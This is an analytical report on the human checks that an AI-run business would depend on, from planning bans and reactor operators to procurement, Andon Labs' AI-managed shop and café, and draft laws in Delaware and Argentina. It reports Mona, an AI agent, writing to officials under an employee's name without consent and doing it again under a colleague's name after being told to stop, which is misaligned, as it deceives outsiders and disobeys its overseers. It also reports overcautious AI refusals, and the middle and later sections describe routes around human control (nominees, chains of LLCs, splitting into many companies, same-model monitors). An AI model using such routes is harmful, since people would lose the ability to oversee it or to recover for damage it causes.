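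Temporary bans on data-centre development had also spread to at least 81 US cities and counties by August 2026, according to a National League of Cities database cited by Utility Dive. That is about one in 280 of the country's roughly 22,600 counties and municipalities. Companies can build elsewhere, but their options are limited because a site also needs transmission lines, fibre-optic cable and often water, and opposition tends to start in places where developers have already found sites.

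A refusal may not end the project either. After the Tucson council voted against annexing Project Blue's site and supplying it with city water, the developer changed the project so that it needed neither. The developer kept the site outside the city limits, replaced a water-based cooling system with one that uses very little water, and made a deal with the local electricity company. State regulators approved the deal that December.

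Moving a project is harder when the refusal covers a whole state, as the Texas pause showed. Abbott could hold up hundreds of projects with one directive, and a company with a half-built data centre could not move it to another state. But he could also lift the pause with another directive. Public opposition lasts longer when it changes who holds office, since a new council can keep refusing projects for years.

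A moratorium usually exempts buildings already in operation, so it could slow the expansion of an AI population but would rarely switch anything off.

### Plants that need licensed operators

Some power plants need approved humans for as long as they run. Amazon, for instance, has a deal to power a Pennsylvania data centre from the Susquehanna nuclear plant. Under federal rules, only a licensed person may handle a reactor's controls, apart from trainees under supervision. A plant with one operating reactor normally needs at least two licensed operators and two licensed senior operators on every shift. A week has 168 hours, so with 40-hour weeks the minimum is

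4 × 168 ÷ 40 ≈ 17 people,

before holidays, illness and training. Each of them has to pass a medical examination, a written test and a practical test.

This dependence is partly on labour, because operators deal with faults that the automatic systems may not handle well. As machines improve, more of it will be dependence on permission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has already accepted smaller crews for simpler designs. In 2021 it agreed that three licensed operators could run up to 12 of NuScale's small reactors from one control room, which is about 13 people for the whole plant by the same calculation.

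A reactor operator has much more power than a nominee director such as Lu Zhang, because the operator can shut the reactor down from the control room within seconds. An AI that owned the plant could not overrule a shutdown with a board resolution, and if it locked the operators out, the commission could suspend the plant's licence.

The AI could choose a different power source. No federal law requires a licensed person at the controls of a gas turbine, a solar farm or a battery, and companies already run many of them remotely. Some cities do require licensed engineers for large boilers. A data centre connected to the grid still relies indirectly on certified operators, because mandatory reliability standards require them in the main real-time positions in grid control rooms. These operators can order a utility to cut off customers when the system is in danger.

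## Procurement and the running of a business

A data centre with planning permission and a grid connection still needs equipment. At $30,000 each, 50,000 AI chips would cost $1.5 billion, and the company must also buy transformers, pumps and cable. Its AI can choose the suppliers and write the orders, which the law will treat as the company's own, but the suppliers can refuse them.

### How an organisation makes a large purchase

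Suppose the company needs a $5 million transformer. It asks several manufacturers for quotations, then checks that they have delivered similar equipment before and that the bank details on the quotations are theirs. Software can do nearly all of this. The manufacturer also checks the buyer. Its credit department asks for financial accounts and references from other suppliers, and its compliance staff check the company's owners and directors against sanctions lists. A new company run by an AI has no accounts or references, and the only person named as its owner or director may be a nominee.

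Credit is the next difficulty, because a seller who delivers before payment is in effect lending money. Sellers often ask a new company for a guarantee from its parent or, if it is small, from its owner personally. An LLC with no members has neither. It could offer to pay in advance. If the chip supplier wanted the whole $1.5 billion six months early, and the company could borrow at 8 per cent a year, the extra interest would be

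$1.5 billion × 0.08 × 0.5 = $60 million,

or 4 per cent of the price. That is affordable, but it only helps if a lender trusts the company more than the supplier did.

The purchase order then fixes the quantity, price, delivery date and terms. Somebody has to insure the transformer in transit and the building it goes into. Insurers ask who controls the business, and a false answer can void the policy. Lenders usually insist on insurance, so a company that an insurer refuses may also lose the loan.

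The carrier wants a signature on delivery. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the sales law of nearly every American state, a buyer who has had a reasonable chance to inspect the goods and does not reject them has accepted them, so acceptance can happen without anyone acting. Contracts for heavy equipment usually require a test at the factory, another on site, and a certificate from the buyer's engineer that releases the final payment.

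Few of these requirements for a human come from the law. Most exist because the seller wants someone to be responsible for the debt, or to explain what happened if the goods turn up in the wrong place. American businesses can generally choose their customers. Discrimination and competition law set limits, but neither protects a company for being run by software. A seller can therefore refuse such a company without a hearing, and often without giving a reason.

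Sellers also want sales. The AI can try dozens of pump manufacturers, and one will probably take payment in advance and ask few questions. A supplier of scarce chips has other customers waiting, so it has little to gain from selling to an awkward one.

### Chips and export licences

Governments also help decide who can buy advanced chips. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses their export. Its guidance of 31 May 2026, summarised by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, confirmed that exporters need a licence to send these chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the recipient is outside China.

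A BIS rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 sets licence requirements for some chip exports. The company receiving the chips must have strict know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised users from reaching them remotely. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The applicant must also list remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

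Another rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, deals with remote use more directly. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). This matters to an AI that rents servers, because the data centre's owner now has a legal reason to find out who is renting them and to keep checking.

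Our data centre is in the United States, so its chips need no export licence. The seller still has to watch for signs that a domestic buyer plans to ship them abroad. A company with no members would puzzle the seller, because the export rules refer to a buyer's ultimate parent and it has none. A cautious seller might decline the sale because it could not rule out a hidden Chinese owner.

However, export controls are about countries and do not require a human to make the buyer's decisions. An LLC with one ordinary American owner would appear to comply even if an AI ran the whole business. The controls are a strong barrier to a company that cannot show who owns it, but they would do little to stop an AI with a respectable proxy.

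### Andon Market

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI models on real-world tasks, has put AI agents in charge of small businesses. Its best-known experiment is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that opened on 1 April 2026. The shop's manager is Luna, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and told to make a profit.

The founders did some things first. They committed to a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, obtained the permits and gave Luna a budget of $100,000, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. The lease alone comes to

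36 × $7,500 = $270,000,

which is nearly three times everything Luna had to spend. The landlord was relying on Andon Labs for the rent, and had little reason to care who chose the candles.

The agent Luna designed the brand, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. It advertised jobs on Indeed and invited 20 candidates to phone interviews, as Good Morning America reported. One of the people it hired, Felix Johnson, negotiated the hourly wage up from $21 to $24. In its post *On Running a Real Business*, written 13 days after the opening, Luna listed a bank account among its tools and gave examples of orders that no human had approved in advance. It took broken software and strategic questions to "the Board", its name for the people at Andon Labs.

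Luna has less autonomy than co-founder Lukas Petersson claimed when he said that it had "full autonomy" apart from the lease. Moneywise's *‘It feels dystopian’*, which repeated the remark, also reported that Andon Labs staff approve significant purchases. Andon Labs is also the workers' legal employer, and it steps in to resolve problems such as how to pay someone for a shift that Luna has cancelled.

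| Task | Who did it | Why a human was involved |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the lease | Andon Labs | Permission |
| Obtaining permits | Andon Labs | Permission |
| Providing the money and the company card | Andon Labs | Permission |
| Employing the staff | Andon Labs | Permission |
| Approving significant purchases | Andon Labs | Precaution |
| Choosing stock, prices and opening hours | Luna | No human needed |
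| Advertising jobs and interviewing | Luna | No human needed |
| Receiving parcels and stocking shelves | Hired staff | Labour |
| Painting the mural | A hired artist | Labour |
| Dismissing a worker | Luna recommended it, and Andon Labs reviewed it and carried it out | Mostly precaution |

The dismissal came in August 2026. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had lost track of its own attendance policy, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna recommended letting the worker go only after Andon Labs told it to look up the policy and reconsider. Pirate Wires (2026) reported that Luna left the dismissal conversation to a human. An employee at the store described Luna as "a damn near non-entity" and the job as the easiest they had ever had.

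Luna's shop lost about $13,000 within its first weeks and had still made no profit by August. The headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) described a shop with no customers that was "losing money fast". Luna estimated that the shop needed to make around $500 a day to break even, about half of which would go on rent. A better model might make the shop profitable, but Andon Labs would still have to sign the lease.

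A human employee at the shop has also depended on a machine's permission. In June, two visitors from a Boston hospital tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline. The employee could not take their money because nobody had authorised the staff to accept payment. The purchase took about two weeks of e-mails.

### A café in Stockholm

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by another agent, Mona, which handles everything from hiring to supplies (Euronews, 2026). Andon Labs again signed the lease and employed the staff. Mona read the lease and listed the next steps, including registering the food business, getting the landlord's approval and paying a $13,000 deposit, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

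Mona got further with officials than Luna had. It obtained a permit for outdoor seating through a police website that did not ask for BankID, the electronic identity that Swedish banks issue to individuals. The police sent back the first application, which included Mona's sketch of a street it had never seen, but approved a later one. Willison (2026) quoted this account in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* and objected that the experiment was wasting the time of people who had not agreed to take part. Willison wanted a human to check any action that affects outsiders.

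The police had to decide on the permit, but the application did not require a human on the applicant's side. A BankID login would have required one, though removing such a login takes only a change to a website. Mona also wrote to the alcohol licensing department under the name of an Andon Labs employee, without asking the employee, because it expected officials to answer a human faster. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did the same with a colleague's name.

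*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the café also passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the café's legal employer was an ordinary company with people in charge, so the inspectors did not have to decide whether an AI could be an employer.

### Project Vend

Andon Labs' shops grew out of Project Vend, in which a version of Claude called Claudius has sold snacks and other goods to Anthropic's staff since 2025. Claudius lost money in the first phase. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported that in the second phase, with newer models and better tools, the business expanded to New York and London and lost money in far fewer weeks.

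Claudius still needed human labour to deliver goods and stack shelves. It could not make payments itself, because Anthropic wanted it to check with a human before every purchase. It also had no authority to employ anyone, but it offered a colleague $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, to guard the fridge.

Claudius and a second agent, acting as its chief executive, were ready to fix the price in advance for a large purchase of onions in January. They cancelled the plan after a member of staff pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. Dependence on humans for legal knowledge should fade as models improve, since the law is easy to look up. The chief executive was generally a weak check on Claudius. It approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same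 weaknesses.

By June 2026, Petersson thought humans could not run the vending machine much better than AI. Petersson guessed that AI might be able to run a company like Walmart in two years and health care in five, with regulation and the unpredictability of the physical world causing most of the delay.

Some human checks in these experiments have lasted longer than others. In December 2025, Claudius had to ask before every purchase. Less than four months later, with no change in the law, Luna had a company card and was placing many orders alone. Andon Labs still signed the lease, held the permits and employed the staff, because landlords and governments wanted a legal person who could be held responsible for the business. None of these experiments has tested what a landlord would do without Andon Labs.

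### Hiring people for errands

An AI without staff can hire people by the task. On RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, people list their skills and hourly rates, and AI agents can book them to deliver things, take photographs or attend events. The site pays them in cryptocurrency, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*.

The site claims an enormous number of registered people, but there seems to be much less work for them. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* reported an early claim of more than 70,000 people and about 70 connected agents, though researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. One agent offered $40 to collect a parcel from a post office, and 30 people applied, but the job remained undone. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) reported no earnings from those two days. According to heise online's *Rent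 a human*, the site later claimed more than 500,000 people in over a hundred countries, but humans had written some of the requests and others were nonsense.

Registering takes almost no effort, so half a million sign-ups are poor evidence that half a million people would turn up, but they do suggest that an AI would have little trouble finding applicants. Most of the advertised tasks are physical work that an AI can't do without a body. Someone who signs for a delivery or attends a meeting in the company's name is closer to a proxy, and an errand site could supply that person too. Such a site is less suitable for finding a director or a guarantor, because a bank expects the same person to be there next year and to have something to lose.

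### Albania's AI minister

Governments have to follow stricter rules than companies about who makes purchasing decisions. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a cabinet minister and said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders to make them free of corruption. Diella had started that January as an assistant on the government's public services website. AKSHI, the state IT agency, had developed it with Microsoft.

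Diella had much less formal power than its title suggested. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so a human was answerable for it from the start. The appointment did not change Albania's procurement law, under which officials of the purchasing public body evaluate the bids and sign the contract. The constitution also requires ministers to be eligible for parliament, and software is not eligible. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional, and its members protested when Diella addressed parliament by video that month.

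A human official who signs whatever Diella recommends would be a legal touchpoint but would have very little practical role. Diella also depends on the people who build it, choose its criteria and supply its data, and those people can be corrupt even if Diella cannot take a bribe. In December 2025, Albania's anti-corruption prosecutors had the head of AKSHI and a deputy placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging the agency's own tenders.

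## Laws that would let AI run companies, and laws against it

Luna and Mona run their businesses through Andon Labs, an ordinary company that signs the leases and employs the staff. Officials in Delaware have drafted a law that would let an AI agent itself be a company's legal manager. Argentina's government has sent its Congress a bill with a similar aim, while several American states have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood.

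In the summer of 2025, Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, thought an AI probably could not start an LLC in the state because of the "human touches" in its company rules, according to GovTech's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*. Patibanda-Sanchez asked the state's AI commission whether Delaware should allow it, and a draft followed within a year.

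### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), which an AI agent would manage. AICs could exist only inside a *regulatory sandbox*, a temporary programme in which businesses try something new under supervision, exempt from some of the usual rules.

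Only an organisation formed under Delaware law could apply, so an individual would have to set up a company first. The applicant would name a human contact, disclose past convictions and judgments, describe the risks, prove that it had enough money and list the state rules it wanted to escape. It would also have to swear that it could shut its AI agent down. The secretary of state's office would review the application within ten business days, and a committee would normally decide within 30 days. Approval takes six votes from the committee's ten voting members, who include the attorney general and the chief justice. Nobody can appeal against a refusal.

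The exemptions cover Delaware's own rules, and a state agency can refuse to waive any rule it administers. Federal law would not change, so an AIC would still have to name a human responsible party to the tax authorities and a human in control to its bank. Spotlight Delaware reported that people who worked on the proposal could not predict which rules applicants would want to avoid.

Once approved, the applicant forms the AIC and becomes its only member. The AI manager then runs the business and can decide to pay profits to the member. Under the Delaware draft, the manager is legally the company's agent, a status the law otherwise reserves for humans and organisations. Courts would presume that the AI knows whatever it can work out from its training, and that it intended any consequence a careful person would have foreseen. A judge could then apply ordinary fraud rules without first deciding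 whether software can intend anything.

An AIC could not do banking or act outside the purpose stated in its founding certificate. It could test its product only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, not an individual, so Luna could not use an AIC to sell candles to passers-by. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer and main drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could do almost any business, including filing lawsuits. But in the June text, only the member can sue in the company's name.

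Each test has to end within 24 months. That limit might suit a company that rents servers and sells software, but our data centre could wait four or five years for its grid connection. No utility would build a substation for a customer that would no longer exist by then.

As of 19 November 2026, nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). Legislators expect to consider it in 2027. Because it imposes a tax, it needs the votes of three-fifths of each house (25 of the 41 representatives and 13 of the 21 senators).

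Delaware collects more than $2 billion a year from the companies registered there, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said a new type of company could help the budget. The sandbox itself would raise very little, because at the proposed annual tax of $1,000, even a thousand AICs would bring in $1 million, or 0.05 per cent of what the state already gets from companies. Larger sums would come later, if the legislature made AICs permanent and they became popular.

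### The people the draft keeps

Several of the human touches survive in the Delaware draft, but the people who provide them have very different amounts of power.

| Role | Must it be a human? | What the person or company can do about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Member | No. In the sandbox it is a Delaware company or similar body | Retrain the AI, look at any record and, unless the operating agreement prevents it, dissolve the AIC |
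| Signer of official filings | The draft does not require it | Refuse to sign |
| Member representative | Yes | Act for the member, within whatever authority the member gives |
| Officer at the registered agent | Yes, and generally present at the office | Pass on legal papers, or resign |
| Sandbox administrator | Yes, the secretary of state or a designee | Suspend the test at once and order the AIC dissolved |

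The member must sign the certificate that creates the AIC, but an agent may sign for the member, and the draft does not require that agent to be a human. Whoever signs does so under penalty of perjury. The member representative must be an "individual", which the draft defines as "a living human being", and agrees to answer to Delaware's courts. The representative does not have to own anything, know anything about AI or approve any of the AIC's decisions, so Lu Zhang would qualify.

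The registered agent must serve more than 50 companies that are not AICs and keep a staffed office in Delaware. Mail-forwarding addresses and virtual offices do not count. A creditor can therefore deliver a summons by hand, but the employee who accepts it has no say in what the AI does.

The memberless company Bayern imagined could not be an AIC, because an AIC dissolves as soon as it has no member. The operating agreement cannot change that, though an ordinary LLC's agreement often can. The draft also prohibits one AIC from being the member of another, so two AICs could not own each other.

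These rules are easier to get around than they look. The ban covers only direct membership, so an AIC might own an ordinary LLC that then becomes the member of a second AIC. Alternatively, the first AIC's only member could be an LLC that has lost its own human members. The draft leaves Delaware's existing LLC statute unchanged, so Bayern's arrangement could reappear in the LLC that owns the AIC. The committee would be the main obstacle, since it sees every application and could ask who owns or controls the applicant.

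The owner's power to dissolve the company is also weaker than the state's. The AIC dissolves "when the member determines", but that ground is not on the list of provisions that an operating agreement cannot vary. An owner could therefore apparently sign it away, perhaps to reassure a lender who wanted the business to continue. The owner also cannot simply take over management. If the AI manager is gone, the owner runs the company temporarily and has 30 days to appoint another AI.

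The administrator, by contrast, can stop an AIC without a court's approval if there are reasonable grounds to believe that it is breaking the law, acting outside its approved purpose or harming Delaware's residents. The only appeal is to the committee. A creditor or the attorney general can also ask the state's business court, the Court of Chancery, to dissolve an AIC that has too little money. An AI would find the officials harder to replace than any other humans in the draft, because it cannot choose who serves as secretary of state.

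### Argentina's automated companies

A bill that President Javier Milei's government sent to Argentina's Congress on 29 May 2026 would permanently change company law. According to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the Argentine law firm Marval, a company could do business entirely through AI agents, with no employees, if its name included the word "Automated". The bill would also create a type of company based on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, with tokens in place of shares. This type is modelled on the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), which follows rules written in software.

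Milei promoted these companies as "non-human corporations". Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, reported that shareholders would be optional but the blockchain company would keep two human roles. A legal representative would act for the company whenever a person's signature is necessary. A promoter would set the company up and have unlimited liability for the obligations it takes on during formation.

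The promoter's unlimited liability for the company's obligations would protect outsiders only until the company is properly registered. The company then takes over those obligations, and outsiders can no longer pursue the promoter for them. Someone harmed by the software two years later would have to seek compensation from the company's assets. The human administrators could be liable for deliberate harm, abusing their powers or breaking the law, but any of these might be hard to prove against an administrator who had merely let the software run.

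The bill's rules for the blockchain company were stricter in this respect than its general permission for automated companies, which did not specify a responsible human. That gap caused much of the opposition. Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, had defended the plan in the Senate in June, arguing that there was no reason to expect such companies to be less safe, according to Ybarra's *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (2026). Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) noted that it is difficult to attribute intention and gather proof when a business has no human operators. Senator Daniel Bensusán, vice-chair of the committee examining the bill, objected that nobody would answer for any damage, according to La Arena's *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA* (2026).

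The government backed down on 19 August, when Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, announced that automated companies would need someone responsible for them, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). She promised control that was "concrete, physical, human". But she also suggested that the management include at least one *persona jurídica* (in Argentine law, a company or other organisation) with enough expertise to control automated systems. iProfesional likewise wrote that the new rule would require a natural or legal person.

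If the law lets a company be the responsible party, an automated company could appoint a firm that specializes in taking responsibility for automated companies, much as nominee firms already supply directors. That firm would have human managers, at least for now, but one of them might be responsible for hundreds of businesses.

The senators had not settled the wording in August, and the full Senate was not due to vote before the second week of September. In late September the bill was still a proposal, and experts interviewed for ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) were still attacking it as a leap into the void. The Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, a separate bill in the lower house, also provides for automated companies, but its title includes human responsibility and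 it would require companies' real owners to be identified.

### States that rule out AI personhood

Idaho passed the first American ban in 2022, denying personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". In 2023, North Dakota excluded the same things from its legal definition of a person. Utah's 2024 law forbids any government body in the state to grant or recognise legal personhood for an AI, and applies the same rule to lakes, plants, the weather and objects in space.

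Judging by those lists, the legislators were at least as worried about legal personhood for rivers as for AI. Campaigners in several countries have asked courts to recognise rivers and forests as legal persons so that somebody can sue on their behalf.

The bans on AI personhood mostly confirm existing law, since no American state treated software as a person before 2022. But they prevent judges from changing that case by case. In those states, an AI could gain rights of its own only if the legislature acted.

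Laws against AI personhood do much less to stop AI from running companies. An AI that runs an LLC does not need to be a person, because the LLC already is one. The Idaho and North Dakota wording does not stop an AI from choosing what the LLC buys. A Delaware AIC would probably be allowed too, since the draft treats the company as separate from its manager. The one argument against it would be that the draft's definition of "person" includes an AI agent when the word refers to the manager, which a Utah official could cite as a reason not to recognise the arrangement.

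A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from owning property or serving as an officer, director or manager of any company. Any such appointment would be void. This would make an AIC impossible to form in Ohio. The bill's effect on a Delaware AIC that opened an office in Columbus is less clear, because Ohio's courts would probably leave the company's internal affairs to Delaware law.

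Even Ohio's bill would let a human manager approve whatever the AI recommends. It would make that manager easier to sue, and might make them more careful, but it would not require them to read what they approve.

### The case for letting AI run companies

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, argue that prohibition would fail because AI agents can already do business and, if the United States gives them no lawful way to do so, will move offshore and onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. They think it is better to give the AI a company that people can find and sue, with money set aside to pay for damage. Nay runs Norm Ai, which is leading the work on the framework with the state.

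How easily an AI could avoid a law by registering a company elsewhere depends on the business. An AI that writes software for stablecoins could use a company registered almost anywhere, or no company at all. A data centre in Ohio is tied to its location. A foreign company could own it, but that might bring more questions, since FinCEN now requires ownership reports only from companies formed abroad.

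The sandbox is also voluntary. A cautious start-up might well apply, because the draft gives its owner a protection that an ordinary LLC does not. If the AIC has enough capital, a court cannot hold the member responsible merely because the AIC was the member's instrument or agent. Somebody who wants to hide an AI's activities would have no reason to apply, because using an ordinary LLC and a nominee is cheaper and involves no committee.

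Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib have proposed a more permanent version, the algorithmic corporation or *A-corp*, which would be run by AIs and owned by humans. They start from the problem that it is hard to know which AI did something. A system can copy itself, divide a task among the copies and then delete them, so a person it has cheated may have nobody to sue. An A-corp would keep the same name and assets even if the AI running it changed, and every action would be traceable to a human owner.

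This would solve much of the identification problem for AIs that use A-corps, but it would give less assurance about control. Shareholders own large companies without knowing what they bought yesterday and rely on directors to find out, but in an A-corp the AI also does the directors' job.

Hoel and Aguirre want the law to require control by a natural person. This goes further than requiring human ownership, because the person must be able to direct the company, not just receive its profits. It would rule out Bayern's memberless LLC, his 1,000 powerless members, and a chain of companies with no human at the end. But a nominee can truthfully claim to have the power to give orders and never give any.

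### Would a human owner stop it?

An owner who could shut an AI-run company down might not want to. Suppose a human puts $10 million into an A-corp that earns $4 million a year. The owner learns that the AI's methods have a 2 per cent chance each year of causing $500 million of damage to other people. The expected damage is

0.02 × $500 million = $10 million a year,

which is more than the company earns, so everyone else would be better off if it stopped. But limited liability means the owner can lose only the investment:

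0.02 × $10 million = $0.2 million a year.

The owner keeps the company running. Adding the loss of future profits doesn't come close to changing that decision, because the expected loss would match the $4 million of earnings only if the owner stood to lose about $200 million.

Limited liability has the same effect on companies run by humans, but, as LoPucki pointed out, their managers and staff can refuse to take part. A passive human owner would be a weaker restraint.

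Zucca has analysed how a business might make the problem worse by splitting itself among many thinly funded entities. Suppose a business with $10 million divides it equally among 100 companies, and one of them causes $5 million of damage. The undivided business could have paid in full, but now the victim gets at most that company's $100,000, or 2 per cent, and the other 99 companies carry on. People have long split businesses this way, taxi owners among them, but running a hundred companies used to require a hundred sets of accounts and a lot of tedious work, which an AI can do cheaply. Requiring each company to have a human owner would not prevent this, because the same person could own all of them.

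The Delaware draft deals with splitting better than a human owner would. Officials set a minimum amount of capital, every new product needs a separate application, and the member has to add money if an AIC's capital falls too low. Creditors can enforce that duty themselves. It is unclear how the duty fits with the member's protection from the AIC's debts, since a large enough debt would always leave the AIC short of capital. A court would have to decide how much the member owed. The duty is also limited by what the member can pay, so if the member is itself a company with little money, the victim may still go unpaid.

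An honest and well-motivated controller would still have to know what was going on. The AI manager of an AIC must record every action it takes, and the member may see any record. At a minute each, someone could check the data-centre company's 10,000 purchases a year in less than half an hour a day. If the company made a million transactions, that would be about 2,740 a day, and reading them would take

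2,740 minutes ÷ 60 ≈ 46 hours a day.

The controller could read a small random sample and all the largest transactions, much as auditors do. That would catch a suspicious $50 million loan, but could easily miss a thousand small payments to the same person. The controller could also ask a second AI to read everything, but how well that works depends heavily on how different the second AI is from the first. In Project Vend, an AI chief executive built on the same model as Claudius did little to restrain Claudius.

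## How fast human requirements disappear, and whether they go together

Nobody can yet measure what Delaware's draft or Argentina's bill would change, so changes to the rules for notaries and doctors are better evidence of how quickly a human requirement can disappear. In the spring of 2020, most American states stopped requiring people to meet a notary in person, and in January 2026 Utah began letting an AI system handle prescription renewal requests.

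### Notaries in 2020

State laws traditionally required a notary to be in the same room as the person signing. In *remote online notarisation*, the two meet by video instead. Virginia passed the first law allowing this in 2011. Wisconsin passed the twenty-third on 5 March 2020, according to JD Supra's *E-Signatures and Remote Online Notarization*.

Then the pandemic made it dangerous to meet in person. New York's governor suspended the in-person rule on 20 March, and Iowa's did the same within days, according to the National Notary Association. On 9 April, the law firm Mayer Brown (2020) found that at least a dozen states with no law on remote notarization had issued emergency orders or guidance, and that another seemed to join every day. Holland & Knight's *Remote Online Notarization* put the total in mid-April at 43 states or more, including those with temporary orders.

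The first 23 states had taken about nine years, or roughly five months each. The next 20 took about 40 days:

40 days ÷ 20 states = 2 days per state.

The real change was slightly larger, because some of the 23 laws were not yet in force. Arizona's governor made that state's law take effect early, on 10 April, according to the National Notary Association's *Law Updates*.

Companies had been selling video notarisation for years before most states were ready to allow it, so the governors only had to permit it. Their orders let notaries work remotely, but a notary still had to watch the signing and could refuse to certify it. An AI-run company that wanted to sell land in May 2020 still needed a human to sign for it, although that person could now sign from home. Video may still weaken the check, because an AI that cannot appear in a notary's office can generate a face and a voice.

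Many of the orders were temporary. Arkansas's was due to lapse with the state of emergency, and Georgia's state bar suggested that people sign wills, trusts and powers of attorney again afterwards, according to JD Supra. Vermont's emergency rules lasted until 2024, the National Notary Association reports. By then, more than forty states had permanent laws, so the emergency mostly brought forward a change already under way.

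California was the largest state to hold out against online notarization. On 4 May 2020, a legislative committee deleted the online notary provisions from a bill, according to the law firm Duane Morris (2020). The state passed a law allowing online notarization in 2023, but it may not take full effect until 2030. The refusal had limited practical effect because California generally accepts documents certified by notaries in other states, many of whom could already serve Californians by video.

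### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah's AI policy office, set up in 2024, runs a regulatory sandbox for AI products. In October 2025, the office and the state's licensing division reached a one-year agreement with a start-up called Doctronic. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets Doctronic's AI authorise a pharmacist to renew a prescription, and the licensing division agrees not to treat this as unlicensed practice. All three parties signed the document, although its title calls it a draft.

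A patient first proves who they are and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system matches the name, checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription, and asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines. If nothing looks wrong, it approves another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. Otherwise it passes the patient to a doctor. The system covers about 190 medicines, none of them controlled substances, and it cannot start a new treatment or change a dose.

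The agreement reduces the doctors' involvement in three phases. They check the first 250 renewals before any reach a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 soon after they do. After that, they check a monthly sample of 5 to 10 per cent. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since slowed this down, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group of medicines now needs its own 250 renewals and the office's approval before it can move to the next phase. In a second pilot, with Legion Health, the office says doctors must agree with the AI more than 98 per cent of the time in the first phase and more than 99 per cent in the next.

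Every renewal still goes out under the name and licence of a human doctor. The office tells the public that this doctor is responsible and that the doctor's licensing standards are unchanged. But under the agreement, the licensing division will not take action against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI handled. Patients can still sue, and the company must carry insurance or cover the cost itself. Even so, a doctor who is named on thousands of renewals and sees one in twenty looks a lot like a nominee director.

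Utah's waiver goes further than the notary orders, which let notaries work remotely but still relied on their judgement. In the later phases of Utah's pilot, the doctor no longer makes the judgement in most cases and is only named on the label.

### What the pilot has found so far

Doctors were still checking every renewal when Doctronic published its first five months of results. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and that the first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91 per cent of them. A second doctor approved most of the rest, so at least one doctor approved 97 per cent. That is an easier standard than approval from a single doctor, and all the doctors worked with Doctronic. The doctors considered 31 per cent of the AI's refusals overly cautious.

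After about three months, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found ways someone might deliberately misuse the system, though the office thought ordinary patients were well protected. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

The service has also been small. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), which draws on records that journalists obtained from the state, gives 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. That is about a quarter, much less than 72 per cent. The figures probably count different things, because some patients presumably give up or fail a check before the AI reaches a decision. If only completed renewals count towards the 250 in each group, then

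600 ÷ 250 = 2.4,

so at most two groups of medicines could have qualified for the second phase by the end of September.

The technology seems to have been mostly ready before the law changed. Doctronic had been answering patients' questions since 2023, and asking a standard set of questions about a blood-pressure pill is not hard for a modern AI model. But Utah's officials did not assume the system was safe, and they have made the doctors' withdrawal depend on how well it performs. Until those results come in, the system depends on doctors partly for their labour.

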